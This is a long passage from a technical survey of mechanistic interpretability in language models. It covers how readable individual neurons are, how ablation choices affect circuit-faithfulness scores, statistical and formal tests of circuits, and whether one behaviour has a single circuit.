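Cammarata made the broadest case for readable neurons in October 2026. In most current language models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Three years earlier, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

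Cammarata credits better tools and newer models for much of the difference, and thinks most of the remaining mixtures are explained by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows from detecting one thing to detecting related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

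The essay also revisits the example that persuaded many people of superposition, a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. The 2020 essay suggested that the network was storing the car feature in those neurons for later use, but Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable. Cammarata finds that 99–100% of them are easily interpretable after design changes that keep the network's size and training data the same.

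These figures depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation has to be before we ignore it. One neuron fires strongly on the *Titanic* and weakly on other voyages and steam engines. It looks like a *Titanic* neuron if we count only the strong activations, but its job is broader and vaguer if we include the weak ones. Cammarata acknowledges this in a note and treats the 90% as a rough guide. Counting poles separately also raises the figures, because a neuron with a different job on each side still counts as two clean poles.

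Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, tested the idea more systematically in November. They traced which earlier neurons drove each activation and which later ones used it, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. Given that description, another model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy, since a random passage is unlikely to contain what the neuron responds to, such as a mention of Colorado. Predicting the neuron's activation word by word is harder. When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with predictions based on its description, they reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from ablation.

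testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that results like these depend on the texts. People want interpretability most when a model does something unexpected, so the post suggests testing neurons on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. The same objection applies to transcoders. The scrambled malware request defeated one of them, and so far we don't know whether neurons would have done better.

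### How many weak activations can we ignore?

Tigges and colleagues ablated the weakest 92.2% of activations, and loss rose by only 2.9%, but that percentage excludes some neurons. Their model is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only a few groups of neurons chosen for it, plus a shared group that is always on. In each layer, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen groups and left the shared group untouched.

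inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that counting the shared group raises the share kept from about 8% to about 18%. If we rank all the active neurons together instead of layer by layer, 12% are enough for the same loss. The post then applies the 2.9% limit to 23 models. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token, but because they have so many more, the number needed still rises:

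| Model family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

A neuron circuit for one behaviour can be small even if a full account of what the model does with a single word would be enormous. Arora and colleagues found circuits of 200 neurons, but these only have to preserve the choice between two verb forms, and the researchers replaced the other neurons with their averages. The table's count of over 100,000 neurons for one token is how many a model needs to keep its predictions nearly intact on general text when all the others are set to zero.

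The threshold also affects readability. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons become easier to interpret as their activations get stronger, and Tigges and colleagues found much the same. A high threshold therefore makes neurons look easier to interpret, but it leaves more of the calculation unexplained. Because loss is averaged, a rise of only 2.9% can hide serious damage to something the model rarely does.

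Transcoders involve a similar compromise. The one for Haiku uses only about 235 features per token, which are far easier to handle than 100,000 neurons, but everything it fails to reproduce ends up in the error nodes. A fair comparison would let features and neurons worsen the model's predictions by the same amount, then count how many of each are needed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* attempts something close to this.

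### Looking at what neurons write

Most attempts to label neurons start from the text that makes them fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, looked instead at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. A given neuron always adds the same vector, and only the vector's size and sign change. Shone and Dunlap used this approach to revisit three common objections to interpreting models through their neurons.

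They used the Jacobian lens to read a neuron's vector. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) explains how researchers build this lens. They measure how small changes in the residual stream at a given layer affect its final value, average this over many prompts, and combine the result with the matrix that produces logits. This gives each token in the vocabulary a direction that makes the model more likely to output that token. If a neuron's vector points along the direction for "John", the neuron promotes "John".

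The first objection to using neurons is that they fire on unrelated inputs, but a neuron can contribute the same thing in each case. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel (John), and it adds "John" both times. An automated description of when the neuron fires didn't mention the name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

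"Adds John" explains what the neuron does for the output but not why it fires on such different questions, so this result doesn't show that 99% of neurons are easy to understand. Shone and Dunlap's 1% and Cammarata's 90% also measure different things, so neither confirms the other.

Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This weakens another objection, that a concept's representation changes between layers, which would make it hard to compare neurons in different places. It also helps researchers trace a circuit across many layers, because the same vector can usually keep the same label.

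Shone and Dunlap partly agree with the last objection, that models spread facts over many neurons. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A circuit for recalling a fact may therefore be understandable even if it contains many neurons.

Linsefors gives a reason to expect features to overlap less in neurons than in the residual stream. The stream has to carry information between all the layers, so there is more need to compress features into shared space. If features shared neurons too, Linsefors argues, the interference would create too much noise. If this is right, researchers might not need transcoders for the MLP blocks but could still use SAEs to read the stream.

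### Which nodes should researchers choose?

Choosing between neurons and features leaves attention largely unexplained. Arora and colleagues also hold attention patterns fixed when they rank neurons, so their method doesn't explain why a head attends to one position rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues suggest explaining this with pairs of features, one at the position the head attends from and one at the position it attends to. But with 200 active features at each position, a single pair of positions has 40,000 combinations. Whole heads are still the most practical nodes when the main question is how information gets from one word to another, as in the Mary and John example.

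Neurons are now a sensible starting point for the MLP blocks. They need no extra training, they leave no reconstruction error, and Arora and colleagues have shown that they can give circuits as small as SAE features do. Transcoders may still be worth training when a neuron circuit is hard to follow because it is too large or its neurons respond to unrelated things, as long as researchers test the resulting account in the original model. In the Texas and California swap, for example, researchers used their account to predict that the original model would change its answer to "Sacramento", and it did.

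## How is a proposed circuit tested?

A search method always returns some subgraph, so researchers need a way to tell good circuits from bad ones. In most tests, they ablate either everything outside the circuit or the circuit itself, and compare the results with the full model's.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for the circuit behind the Mary and John task, and later work mostly uses variations on them. In the formulas below, M is the full model, C is the circuit, and F is the average score on the task, such as the logit difference. K is a possibly empty set of parts in the circuit, and M \ K is the model with those parts knocked out.

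- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(M \ K) − F(C \ K)| should be small for every possible K.
- Minimality: for every part v in the circuit, there should be some K for which |F(C \ K) − F(C \ (K ∪ {v}))| is large.

These differences are hard to compare between tasks, because a gap of 0.5 may be small on one task and large on another. Arora and colleagues use normalised versions instead. Here ∅ is the model with every part ablated, and C̄ is everything outside the circuit:

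faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

completeness = (F(C̄) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The name "completeness" is confusing because a lower score means a more complete circuit.

Suppose a model scores 1 with every part ablated. Part A adds 3.2 and part S adds 0.8, so the full model scores 5. If the proposed circuit is A, we test it by ablating S, which leaves a score of 4.2. Normalised faithfulness subtracts the 1 point the model scores without either part, giving (4.2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.8. Dividing 4.2 by 5 would give 0.84, but it would count that 1 point as part of A's contribution. With only A ablated, the model scores 1.8, so completeness is (1.8 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.2.

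Now we add a part B that does the same job as A. The model gets the same 3.2 points whether one or both of them are working.

| Parts left running | Score without B in the model | Score with B in the model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 5 |
| Only A | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| All except A | 1.8 | 5 |
| None | 1 | 1 |

The faithfulness of A is still 0.8, but its completeness has risen from 0.2 to 1, the score of a circuit that did nothing. A is still sufficient for most of the behaviour but no longer necessary for any of it. Before we added B, the two scores had to sum to 1 because the parts' contributions added up. Completeness tells us something that faithfulness doesn't when parts can replace or cancel one another, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do.

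Redundancy also complicates minimality. In a circuit made of A and B, where each can do the other's job, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both look useless. Wang and colleagues' definition lets us knock out B first. Removing A then lowers the score from 4.2 to 1, so A counts as needed. Their standard was lenient, though. They accepted a head if they could find some set of other components in the circuit to knock out first, such that removing the head then changed the score by at least 1% of the full model's score.

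Completeness is much harder to check, because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets K. Wang and colleagues could test only a sample of these, and they found the large failures only by deliberately searching for them. Like earlier work, *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) avoids this sampling problem by removing the whole circuit at once and testing what is left. That takes one test instead of millions, but it can't show what happens when only some of the circuit is missing.

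Normalised scores can also fall well outside the expected range. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports faithfulness scores of 0.07 and 0.23 for two circuits in Gemma 2 2B, and scores far above 1 for some circuits in a smaller model. A circuit can score above 1 when it omits parts of the model that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers.

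*Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* proposes measuring the circuit's accuracy on the task instead. Accuracy is easier to interpret, but a model and a circuit could each be right 90% of the time while making mistakes on different inputs.

### What should replace the missing parts?

Every one of these scores depends on what researchers put in place of the parts they remove. The three usual choices have different weaknesses:

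| Replacement | What it removes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | All of the part's output | Later parts may fail because zero is an unfamiliar input, even if they didn't need the information |
| Mean over many inputs | Whatever varies between those inputs | The mean may be a value that never occurs, and it depends on which inputs researchers average |
| Resampled value from another input | Whatever differs between the two inputs | The new value may push the model towards a different answer |

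Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference when the first name in a sentence is the right answer, and subtracts 2 when the second name is. Its mean output over a balanced set of sentences is zero. On a sentence where the first name is right, replacing the output with zero or the mean therefore lowers the logit difference by 2. Replacing it with the output from a sentence where the second name is right lowers the difference by 4, because the head now favors the wrong name. This makes the same head look twice as important. However, the head never outputs zero in normal use, so later parts of the model may respond to zero in ways they otherwise wouldn't.

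Replacing an activation with its mean or a resampled value keeps whatever the inputs have in common, so neither method can show why the model predicts a name at all.

### How much do these choices change the score?

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. The studies differed in how finely they divided the model, whether they ablated nodes or connections, what values they substituted for the ablated ones, and whether they treated each word position separately.

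Miller and colleagues then retested the circuit for the Mary and John task, which had originally recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Using resampled values instead of means lowered it, although when ablating connections the drop could have been due to chance. Ignoring word positions also lowered it. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as particular connections at particular positions, so a test at that level should suit it best, but the median score was well over 100%.

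The score also depends on whether we average across sentences before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. If we average first, the circuit recovers 1.75 out of 2.05, or 85%. If we calculate a percentage for each sentence first, we get 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave much higher scores. On a few sentences the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero, because we divide by it.

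Scores on the more ordinary sentences also varied a lot. The circuit scored higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence, and the middle half of the scores could span about 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but differs from it on many individual sentences.

These choices can also change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. It computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One attention head uses the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. If we resample from another input, the head still receives the right positions, so the circuit can omit the connection that carries them. If we use zeros, we destroy the positions, so the circuit must include that connection.

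This explains why earlier search methods had seemed to do badly on such models. Conmy and colleagues had searched with resampled values but compared the results with the circuit needed when values are replaced with zeros. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for the search and the comparison, and adapted two of the methods to work on connections, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly. They conclude that a set of prompts determines a circuit only when researchers also specify the ablation.

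### Hypothesis tests on six circuits

Even with a fixed method, it is hard to know whether 87% is a good score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tried to answer this in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* by running statistical tests on six published circuits. Two were in transformers compiled from known programs. Two were in GPT-2 small, one for the Mary and John task and one for comparing years. The last two were in very small transformers, one for continuing repeated sequences (induction) and one for filling in variable names in the documentation of Python code.

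They began with three strict tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit should do better than the full model on about half of the inputs, give or take 10 percentage points.
- **Independence.** Once researchers remove the circuit, the scores of what is left should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should matter more than removing a useless one. To get edges that are presumably useless, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

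| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Comparing years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The paper's main results list the Python circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges mattered significantly. Shi and colleagues could also remove about half of the edges from the years circuit, and about a fifth from the Mary and John circuit, with little effect on faithfulness, so neither circuit was minimal either.

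In the equivalence test, the Mary and John circuit beat the full model on 24% of sentences, and the other three circuits that researchers had discovered did so on 10% or fewer. A circuit with a low score fails the test, but it is not necessarily a poor approximation of the model. A circuit that trailed the model by a tiny amount on every input would score 0%, even though it would be an excellent approximation. The independence test, by contrast, can be too easy to pass. A circuit passes if researchers fail to detect a relationship, which is more likely when they have little data, and the induction test used only 40 sequences. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often this test misses a real relationship.

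They also compared the circuits with random ones, built by adding random paths from input to output until the subgraph reached a chosen size. Beating random circuits of equal size is easy, since a small random subgraph will rarely contain a complete working mechanism. The Mary and John circuit and the years circuit were significantly more faithful than even random circuits with 90% as many edges as the whole model. The induction and Python circuits beat random circuits of up to about 30% of the model's size.

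Removing each of the four discovered circuits also did more damage than removing the same number of random edges from the rest of the model. When the random edges could come from anywhere in the model, including the circuit itself, removing the Python circuit no longer did more damage than removing random edges.

When Shi and colleagues used values from corrupted prompts, removing either of the two circuits in GPT-2 small did more damage than removing the entire model. This didn't happen when they used zeros. One possible reason is that a fully corrupted model is processing a different, coherent sentence, while a partly corrupted one has to combine conflicting information. A large drop in performance after removing a circuit is therefore not enough to show that the circuit is a good one.

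### Testing the explanation

The scores described so far depend only on which parts researchers keep. If Wang and colleagues had swapped the labels "name mover" and "S-inhibition", their explanation would have been wrong, but every score would have been the same.

The chosen inputs can also fit two explanations, and tests on those inputs alone can't distinguish between them. In the original Mary and John sentences, John is both the repeated name and the subject of the last clause, so the model could find the right answer by ruling out the repeated name or by ruling out the subject. In the sentences that repeat both names, John is still the subject, but the model makes many more mistakes, which suggests that it relies on repetition.

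Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests this kind of claim more systematically. The explanation has to specify what information each part of the circuit carries. Researchers then replace each part's activation with its activation on another input, which must match the original in that information but may differ in every other way. If the explanation is right, the output should hardly change. Unlike ordinary resampling, which replaces only activations outside the circuit, causal scrubbing also replaces activations inside it.

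For example, suppose the claim is that the S-inhibition heads pass on only the position of the repeated name. We could test this by replacing their outputs with those from any sentence that has the repeated name in the same position, whatever the names are. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test, with the right position but a random name. The logit difference fell by 31%, so position accounts for most of the heads' effect, but not all of it.

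A strict version of causal scrubbing treats every path through the network separately. Miller and colleagues left it out of their experiments because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. At each of GPT-2 small's twelve layers, a path can go through one of twelve heads or none, which gives 13¹², or about 23 trillion, paths before counting MLP blocks. A vague explanation can also pass the test too easily. If the explanation is that a head uses everything in the sentence, the only matching input is the original sentence, so swapping in a matching input changes nothing.

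In causal abstraction, researchers start from a simple algorithm and check whether the network's internal steps correspond to it. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think it first adds the first two and stores the result in a particular set of activations. We run it on 4, 5 and 6, and save those activations, which should represent 9. Then we run it on 1, 2 and 3, but insert the saved activations. If we are right, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention, and the proportion of swaps that give the predicted output is the interchange-intervention accuracy. The Texas and California swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku was a test of this general kind.

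Méloux and colleagues show how such swaps can expose an incomplete circuit. In their example, parts A and B each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either part does. A circuit containing only B gives the right output for both inputs, so ablation doesn't reveal that A is missing. But if we set A to 1 when the input is 0, the full network outputs 1, while the circuit containing only B outputs 0.

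High interchange-intervention accuracy doesn't prove that the network uses the proposed algorithm, because an incompatible algorithm might score just as well. Researchers also have to choose how to match the algorithm's variables to the network's activations, and a flexible enough matching can succeed even if the network doesn't use that algorithm. Méloux and colleagues cite a proof that existing causal abstraction methods can find explanations even for random networks.

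### What would the method find in an untrained network?

That last problem is an example of the "dead salmon" in the title of Méloux and colleagues' paper. In December 2025 they argued that researchers should routinely run their methods on randomised copies of a network and compare the results. The comparison gives a p-value:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

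With 20 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Researchers tested probes by comparing a trained model with copies that had random weights. In one experiment, probes used the activations of BERT, an older language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. In a second experiment, probes for parts of speech did better than those on the random copies only in the middle layers. Much of the information the probes need is already in the token embeddings, and random layers can preserve it.

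Méloux and colleagues got a different result when they trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from another model's activations. For the control, they kept the model's embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. By the final layers, the probes were clearly more accurate on the trained model than on the control, so the trained model had learned something about geography beyond what its embeddings contained.

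Since these experiments used probes, we can't infer from them how many published circuits would fail the same test. Méloux and colleagues give some reason for concern, citing exhaustive searches of toy networks that found circuits even when the weights were random. Conmy and colleagues ran an early control of this kind on a transformer with shuffled weights. Researchers can also randomise a single block instead of the whole network, which takes no retraining and at most one extra forward pass.

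### Proving that a circuit matches the model

Testing a circuit on a sample of inputs can't rule out failure on an untested input. Hadad, Katz and Bassan's *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) replaces sampling with proof for a few small image networks.

They proved two kinds of guarantee. For the first, they took a few images and considered every image in which no pixel differed from one of these by more than a small amount, ε. The circuit's output had to stay within a tolerance, δ, of the full network's output throughout this region. For the second, they kept the images fixed but let the activations outside the circuit take any values they could have for some image in such a region. The result therefore doesn't depend on choosing a particular replacement value, such as zero or the mean.

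To get a proof, they joined a copy of the circuit to the full network and used a program called a verifier to put a limit on how far apart the two outputs could be. For the first guarantee, they compared circuits found with these proofs to circuits found by testing sample images:

| Network's task | Parts in the network | Average size of sampled circuits | Sampled circuits that held across the region | Average size of proven circuits | Average time to find a proven circuit |
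|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

A filter is a set of weights that a convolutional network applies at every position in the image. Finding a circuit by sampling took less than a second on average, but most of those circuits failed on some input very close to the images used to find them. The proven circuits were only slightly larger than the sampled ones. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found using zeros or means as replacement values met the second guarantee, which requires a circuit to hold for all the allowed replacement values.

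In these comparisons, each circuit's guarantee covered only inputs close to three images, and for the digits, no pixel could change by more than 0.01. The main digit test required only that the right digit's logit change by no more than 2, so a circuit could pass and still give a wrong digit a higher logit. Hadad and colleagues therefore also ran a version in which the right digit had to stay ahead of its closest rival, and 73% of the sampled circuits met this condition.

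They also distinguished four meanings of "minimal" and illustrated them with a small network that computes XOR, which is 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. In a slightly adapted version of their example, the network takes inputs x and y and outputs the XOR of six parts. Part 1 outputs y, parts 2 and 3 each output x, parts 4 and 5 each output x XOR y, and part 6 always outputs 0. Two equal values cancel under XOR, so the whole network outputs y. A circuit is faithful if it also outputs y.

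| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one part we can't remove | All six parts (we can't remove part 1, but we can remove part 6) |
| Locally minimal | We can't remove any single part | Parts 1, 2 and 3 (but we can remove 2 and 3 together) |
| Subset-minimal | We can't remove any part or group of parts | Parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | Part 1 |

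Removing one part at a time, as ACDC does with edges, can therefore leave a circuit larger than necessary. Hadad and colleagues proved that a single pass of this kind gives a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The XOR network doesn't meet this condition, because part 1 is faithful alone but parts 1 and 2 together are not.

They also proved that the condition does hold when a circuit must satisfy both guarantees at once, if the region for replacement values includes the region for inputs. The proof also assumes that if we combine some activations from one image in the region with the rest from another, some image in the region produces that combination. This is a strong assumption for a real network, where activations in different parts tend to depend on one another.

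Finding the smallest circuit takes more work. Hadad and colleagues looked for small groups of parts whose removal breaks the full network. If adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, every faithful circuit must contain at least one part from each of these groups. No faithful circuit can then be smaller than the smallest set that includes a part from every group. On the digit network, some of their circuits were exactly this size, so no smaller faithful circuit could exist.

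None of these proofs covers a language model. The largest network had 72 parts, while GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges even when its nodes are whole attention heads and MLP blocks. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to work on larger networks as verifiers improve, but say current verifiers are limited on state-of-the-art models.

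## Does each behaviour have one circuit of its own?

Researchers often write about "the" circuit for a task, as if the model had exactly one. But a circuit can pass every test described so far while a quite different subgraph passes them too. The phrase makes four claims at once:

- Uniqueness: no substantially different subgraph would pass the same tests.
- Stability: researchers who make different but reasonable choices of method get much the same subgraph.
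- Consistency: the model relies on the same parts for every input in the task.
- Specificity: those parts matter more for this task than for other tasks.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. If a model needs one MLP block for every kind of text, that block is consistent but not specific. A deterministic search returns the same subgraph every time, even if a dozen others would have passed. All four claims are about a single trained network. Networks trained separately on the same task can learn different algorithms, and researchers have found two for modular addition.

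### Listing every explanation of a tiny network

Nobody can try every subgraph of GPT-2 small to check whether a circuit is unique, because a graph with 32,000 edges has 2^32,000 subgraphs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the XOR of two inputs. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. Méloux and colleagues asked whether the usual standards of interpretability similarly allow only one explanation.

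They found several explanations whether they started from a circuit or from a proposed algorithm. More than one circuit reproduced the network's outputs perfectly, and a single circuit could be read as logic gates in several consistent ways. More than one algorithm reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%, and the same algorithm fitted more than one set of neurons.

A made-up network shows how this can happen. It has inputs A and B and four neurons:

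- n₁ = ReLU(A − B)
- n₂ = ReLU(B − A)
- n₃ = A + B
- n₄ = ReLU(A + B − 1)

The network answers "yes" if n₁ + n₂ + n₃ − 2n₄ is above 0.5.

| A, B | n₁ + n₂ | n₃ − 2n₄ |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

If we set n₃ and n₄ to zero, n₁ and n₂ compute XOR as "A without B, or B without A". If we set n₁ and n₂ to zero, n₃ and n₄ compute it as "at least one, but not both". The two circuits share no neurons and use different algorithms, and both run on every input. No further fact makes one of them the real circuit.

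Méloux and colleagues suggest that any explanation that works may satisfy someone who only wants to predict or change what a network does. Anyone who wants a unique explanation needs stricter standards, and the researchers suggest requiring explanations to pass several different kinds of test. Their networks were tiny, so the results don't show whether language models have the same problem.

### Two circuits for Mary and John

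*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, from May 2026, describes a search for rival circuits in GPT-2 small. The researchers used DiscoGP, the mask-learning method that requires a circuit to work with zeros everywhere else. They ran it once to get a set of edges, R. Then they ran it again with an extra penalty for reusing those edges:

overlap penalty = (1 / |E|) × Σ σ(lₑ), summed over every edge e in R

Here |E| is the number of edges in the full graph, lₑ is a score that training adjusts for each edge, and σ turns that score into the probability of keeping the edge. DiscoGP already applies a similar penalty to every edge to keep circuits small. If that penalty has weight λₛ and the penalty for reusing edges has weight λₒ, the total penalty is at most λₛ / |E| for keeping a new edge and at most (λₛ + λₒ) / |E| for keeping one from the first circuit. The second search therefore reuses an edge only if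 its benefit outweighs the extra penalty.

On the task with Mary and John, this produced two circuits:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of the model's edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Accuracy here means ranking the right name above the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The two circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in either, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the overlap is roughly twice what chance would give. On eight other sets of prompts, mostly about grammar, pairs of circuits scored between 91% and 100% and overlapped by 5% to 11%.

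The two circuits overlapped much more in their nodes (heads and MLP blocks) than in their edges, so they mainly connect similar parts in different ways.

The researchers also ran the search 20 times and found only 11 edges that appeared in every circuit, or 20 edges without the overlap penalty. The overlap between pairs of circuits is better evidence, because few of a circuit's edges would appear in all 20 runs even if each run were fairly reliable. If every run independently found 80% of a true circuit's edges, only about 1% of those edges would appear in all 20 (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01).

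Other search methods also gave varying circuits. ACDC's result changed when the researchers tested the heads within each layer in a different order, and EAP's changed when they replaced the names in the sentences. With Edge Pruning, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 34% when they had to match all of the model's next-word probabilities, and by 6.4% when they only had to choose between the two names. Some of the variation therefore comes from the looser requirement, since there are many more ways to get one choice right than to match 50,000 probabilities.

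The paper also gives a mathematical argument for why rival circuits should exist. It treats a circuit's effect on the output as roughly the sum of contributions from its edges. If we round the outputs to a grid and there are more possible circuits than grid points, at least two circuits must round to the same point, so their outputs are nearly equal. If the model's answers also score far enough above the alternatives, the small difference between the two circuits won't change any answers.

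How much this guarantees depends on how many outputs the circuits have to match. The proof counts one edge for each head and MLP block, which gives GPT-2 small 156 edges and at most about 6 × 10⁴⁵ circuits of any one size. If we divide each output into 100 steps, D outputs give 100ᴰ grid points, so the proof guarantees a match on at most 22 outputs. A finer graph would raise that limit. The assumption that contributions add up is also doubtful when a circuit leaves out 96% of the edges.

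### Did the search find these circuits or build them?

The researchers believe that their circuits are already active when the model runs normally, unlike backup heads, which take over after damage. Their own results give some reason to doubt this. When they removed circuit A, the rest of the model did no better than guessing, even though it still had 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges. GPT-2 small's two circuits are therefore not spare copies like the two pairs of neurons in the made-up XOR network, where one pair still works after the other is removed. Perhaps both circuits depend on the 96 edges they share, or perhaps B gives the right answer only when the search has also silenced the edges that would interfere with it.

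The smallest circuit in the paper is a chain of three edges that gave the right name 86.7% of the time. The researchers found it by searching the subsets of the 11 common edges. It runs from the words to the first MLP block, then to the value input of one attention head (head 7 in layer 10), and then to the output.

Wang and colleagues had classed this head as one of the two negative name movers, which lower the logits of names they attend to. In the three-edge circuit, nothing feeds the head's queries or keys, so it should attend to all words equally. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the logit of "John" more, which would give the right answer, but only by counting names. In the full model, the head attends mainly to "Mary", the right answer, and lowers its logit. If this reading is correct, the search has produced a circuit that uses a method the full model doesn't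 normally use.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that none of the three edges is indispensable. Removing any one from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two reduced it to about 31%, which is puzzling, since breaking a chain in one place should already stop it from working. When the researchers barred all three edges from the search, they found no circuit that scored above 80% on the whole task. They did find sparse, accurate circuits after splitting the sentences into those that name Mary first and those that name John first. The three edges together therefore look dispensable only if we treat the task as two tasks.

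Conmy and colleagues' test on shuffled weights suggests that mask learning can partly build a circuit where none exists. Running the overlap search on GPT-2 small with shuffled weights would show how many rival circuits the search can build. The results so far establish that many subgraphs can do the task with everything else switched off, but they are weaker evidence that the intact model does the task in many ways.

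### Could different circuits be the same mechanism?

Two circuits can also have different parts but compute the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a copying task. The model sees five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and the same five words again, and has to predict the target. The rule never changes, but the words can be rare or common. The researchers used four ranges of word frequency and a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions on each of five Pythia models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and got 75 circuits.

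Circuits found with words of similar frequency overlapped slightly more than circuits found with words of different frequencies. For the largest model, the average overlaps were 38.5% and 36.6%. Someone looking only at the graphs might conclude that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

To test that, Bayat Makou and colleagues began with the edges that appeared in the circuits for all five conditions. In the largest model, this core alone recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. They then added the edges found for just one frequency range. These helped almost equally on all words, raising accuracy by 75.6 percentage points in that range and by 73.3 points in the others. Across the five models, the gain on other ranges was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own range. Adding the edges common to at least three conditions also closed at least 99% of the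 gap in every model but the smallest. The circuit seems to need some edges beyond the core, and small differences between inputs seem to affect which ones ACDC keeps.

The researchers also copied the model's internal state at the last word from one prompt to another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts used equally common words.

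To check whether these tests could detect two mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token: copy a word from the prompt or recall an answer from a memorised table. Six models learned both rules and, according to separate ablations, used different parts for each. In these models, the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same rule.

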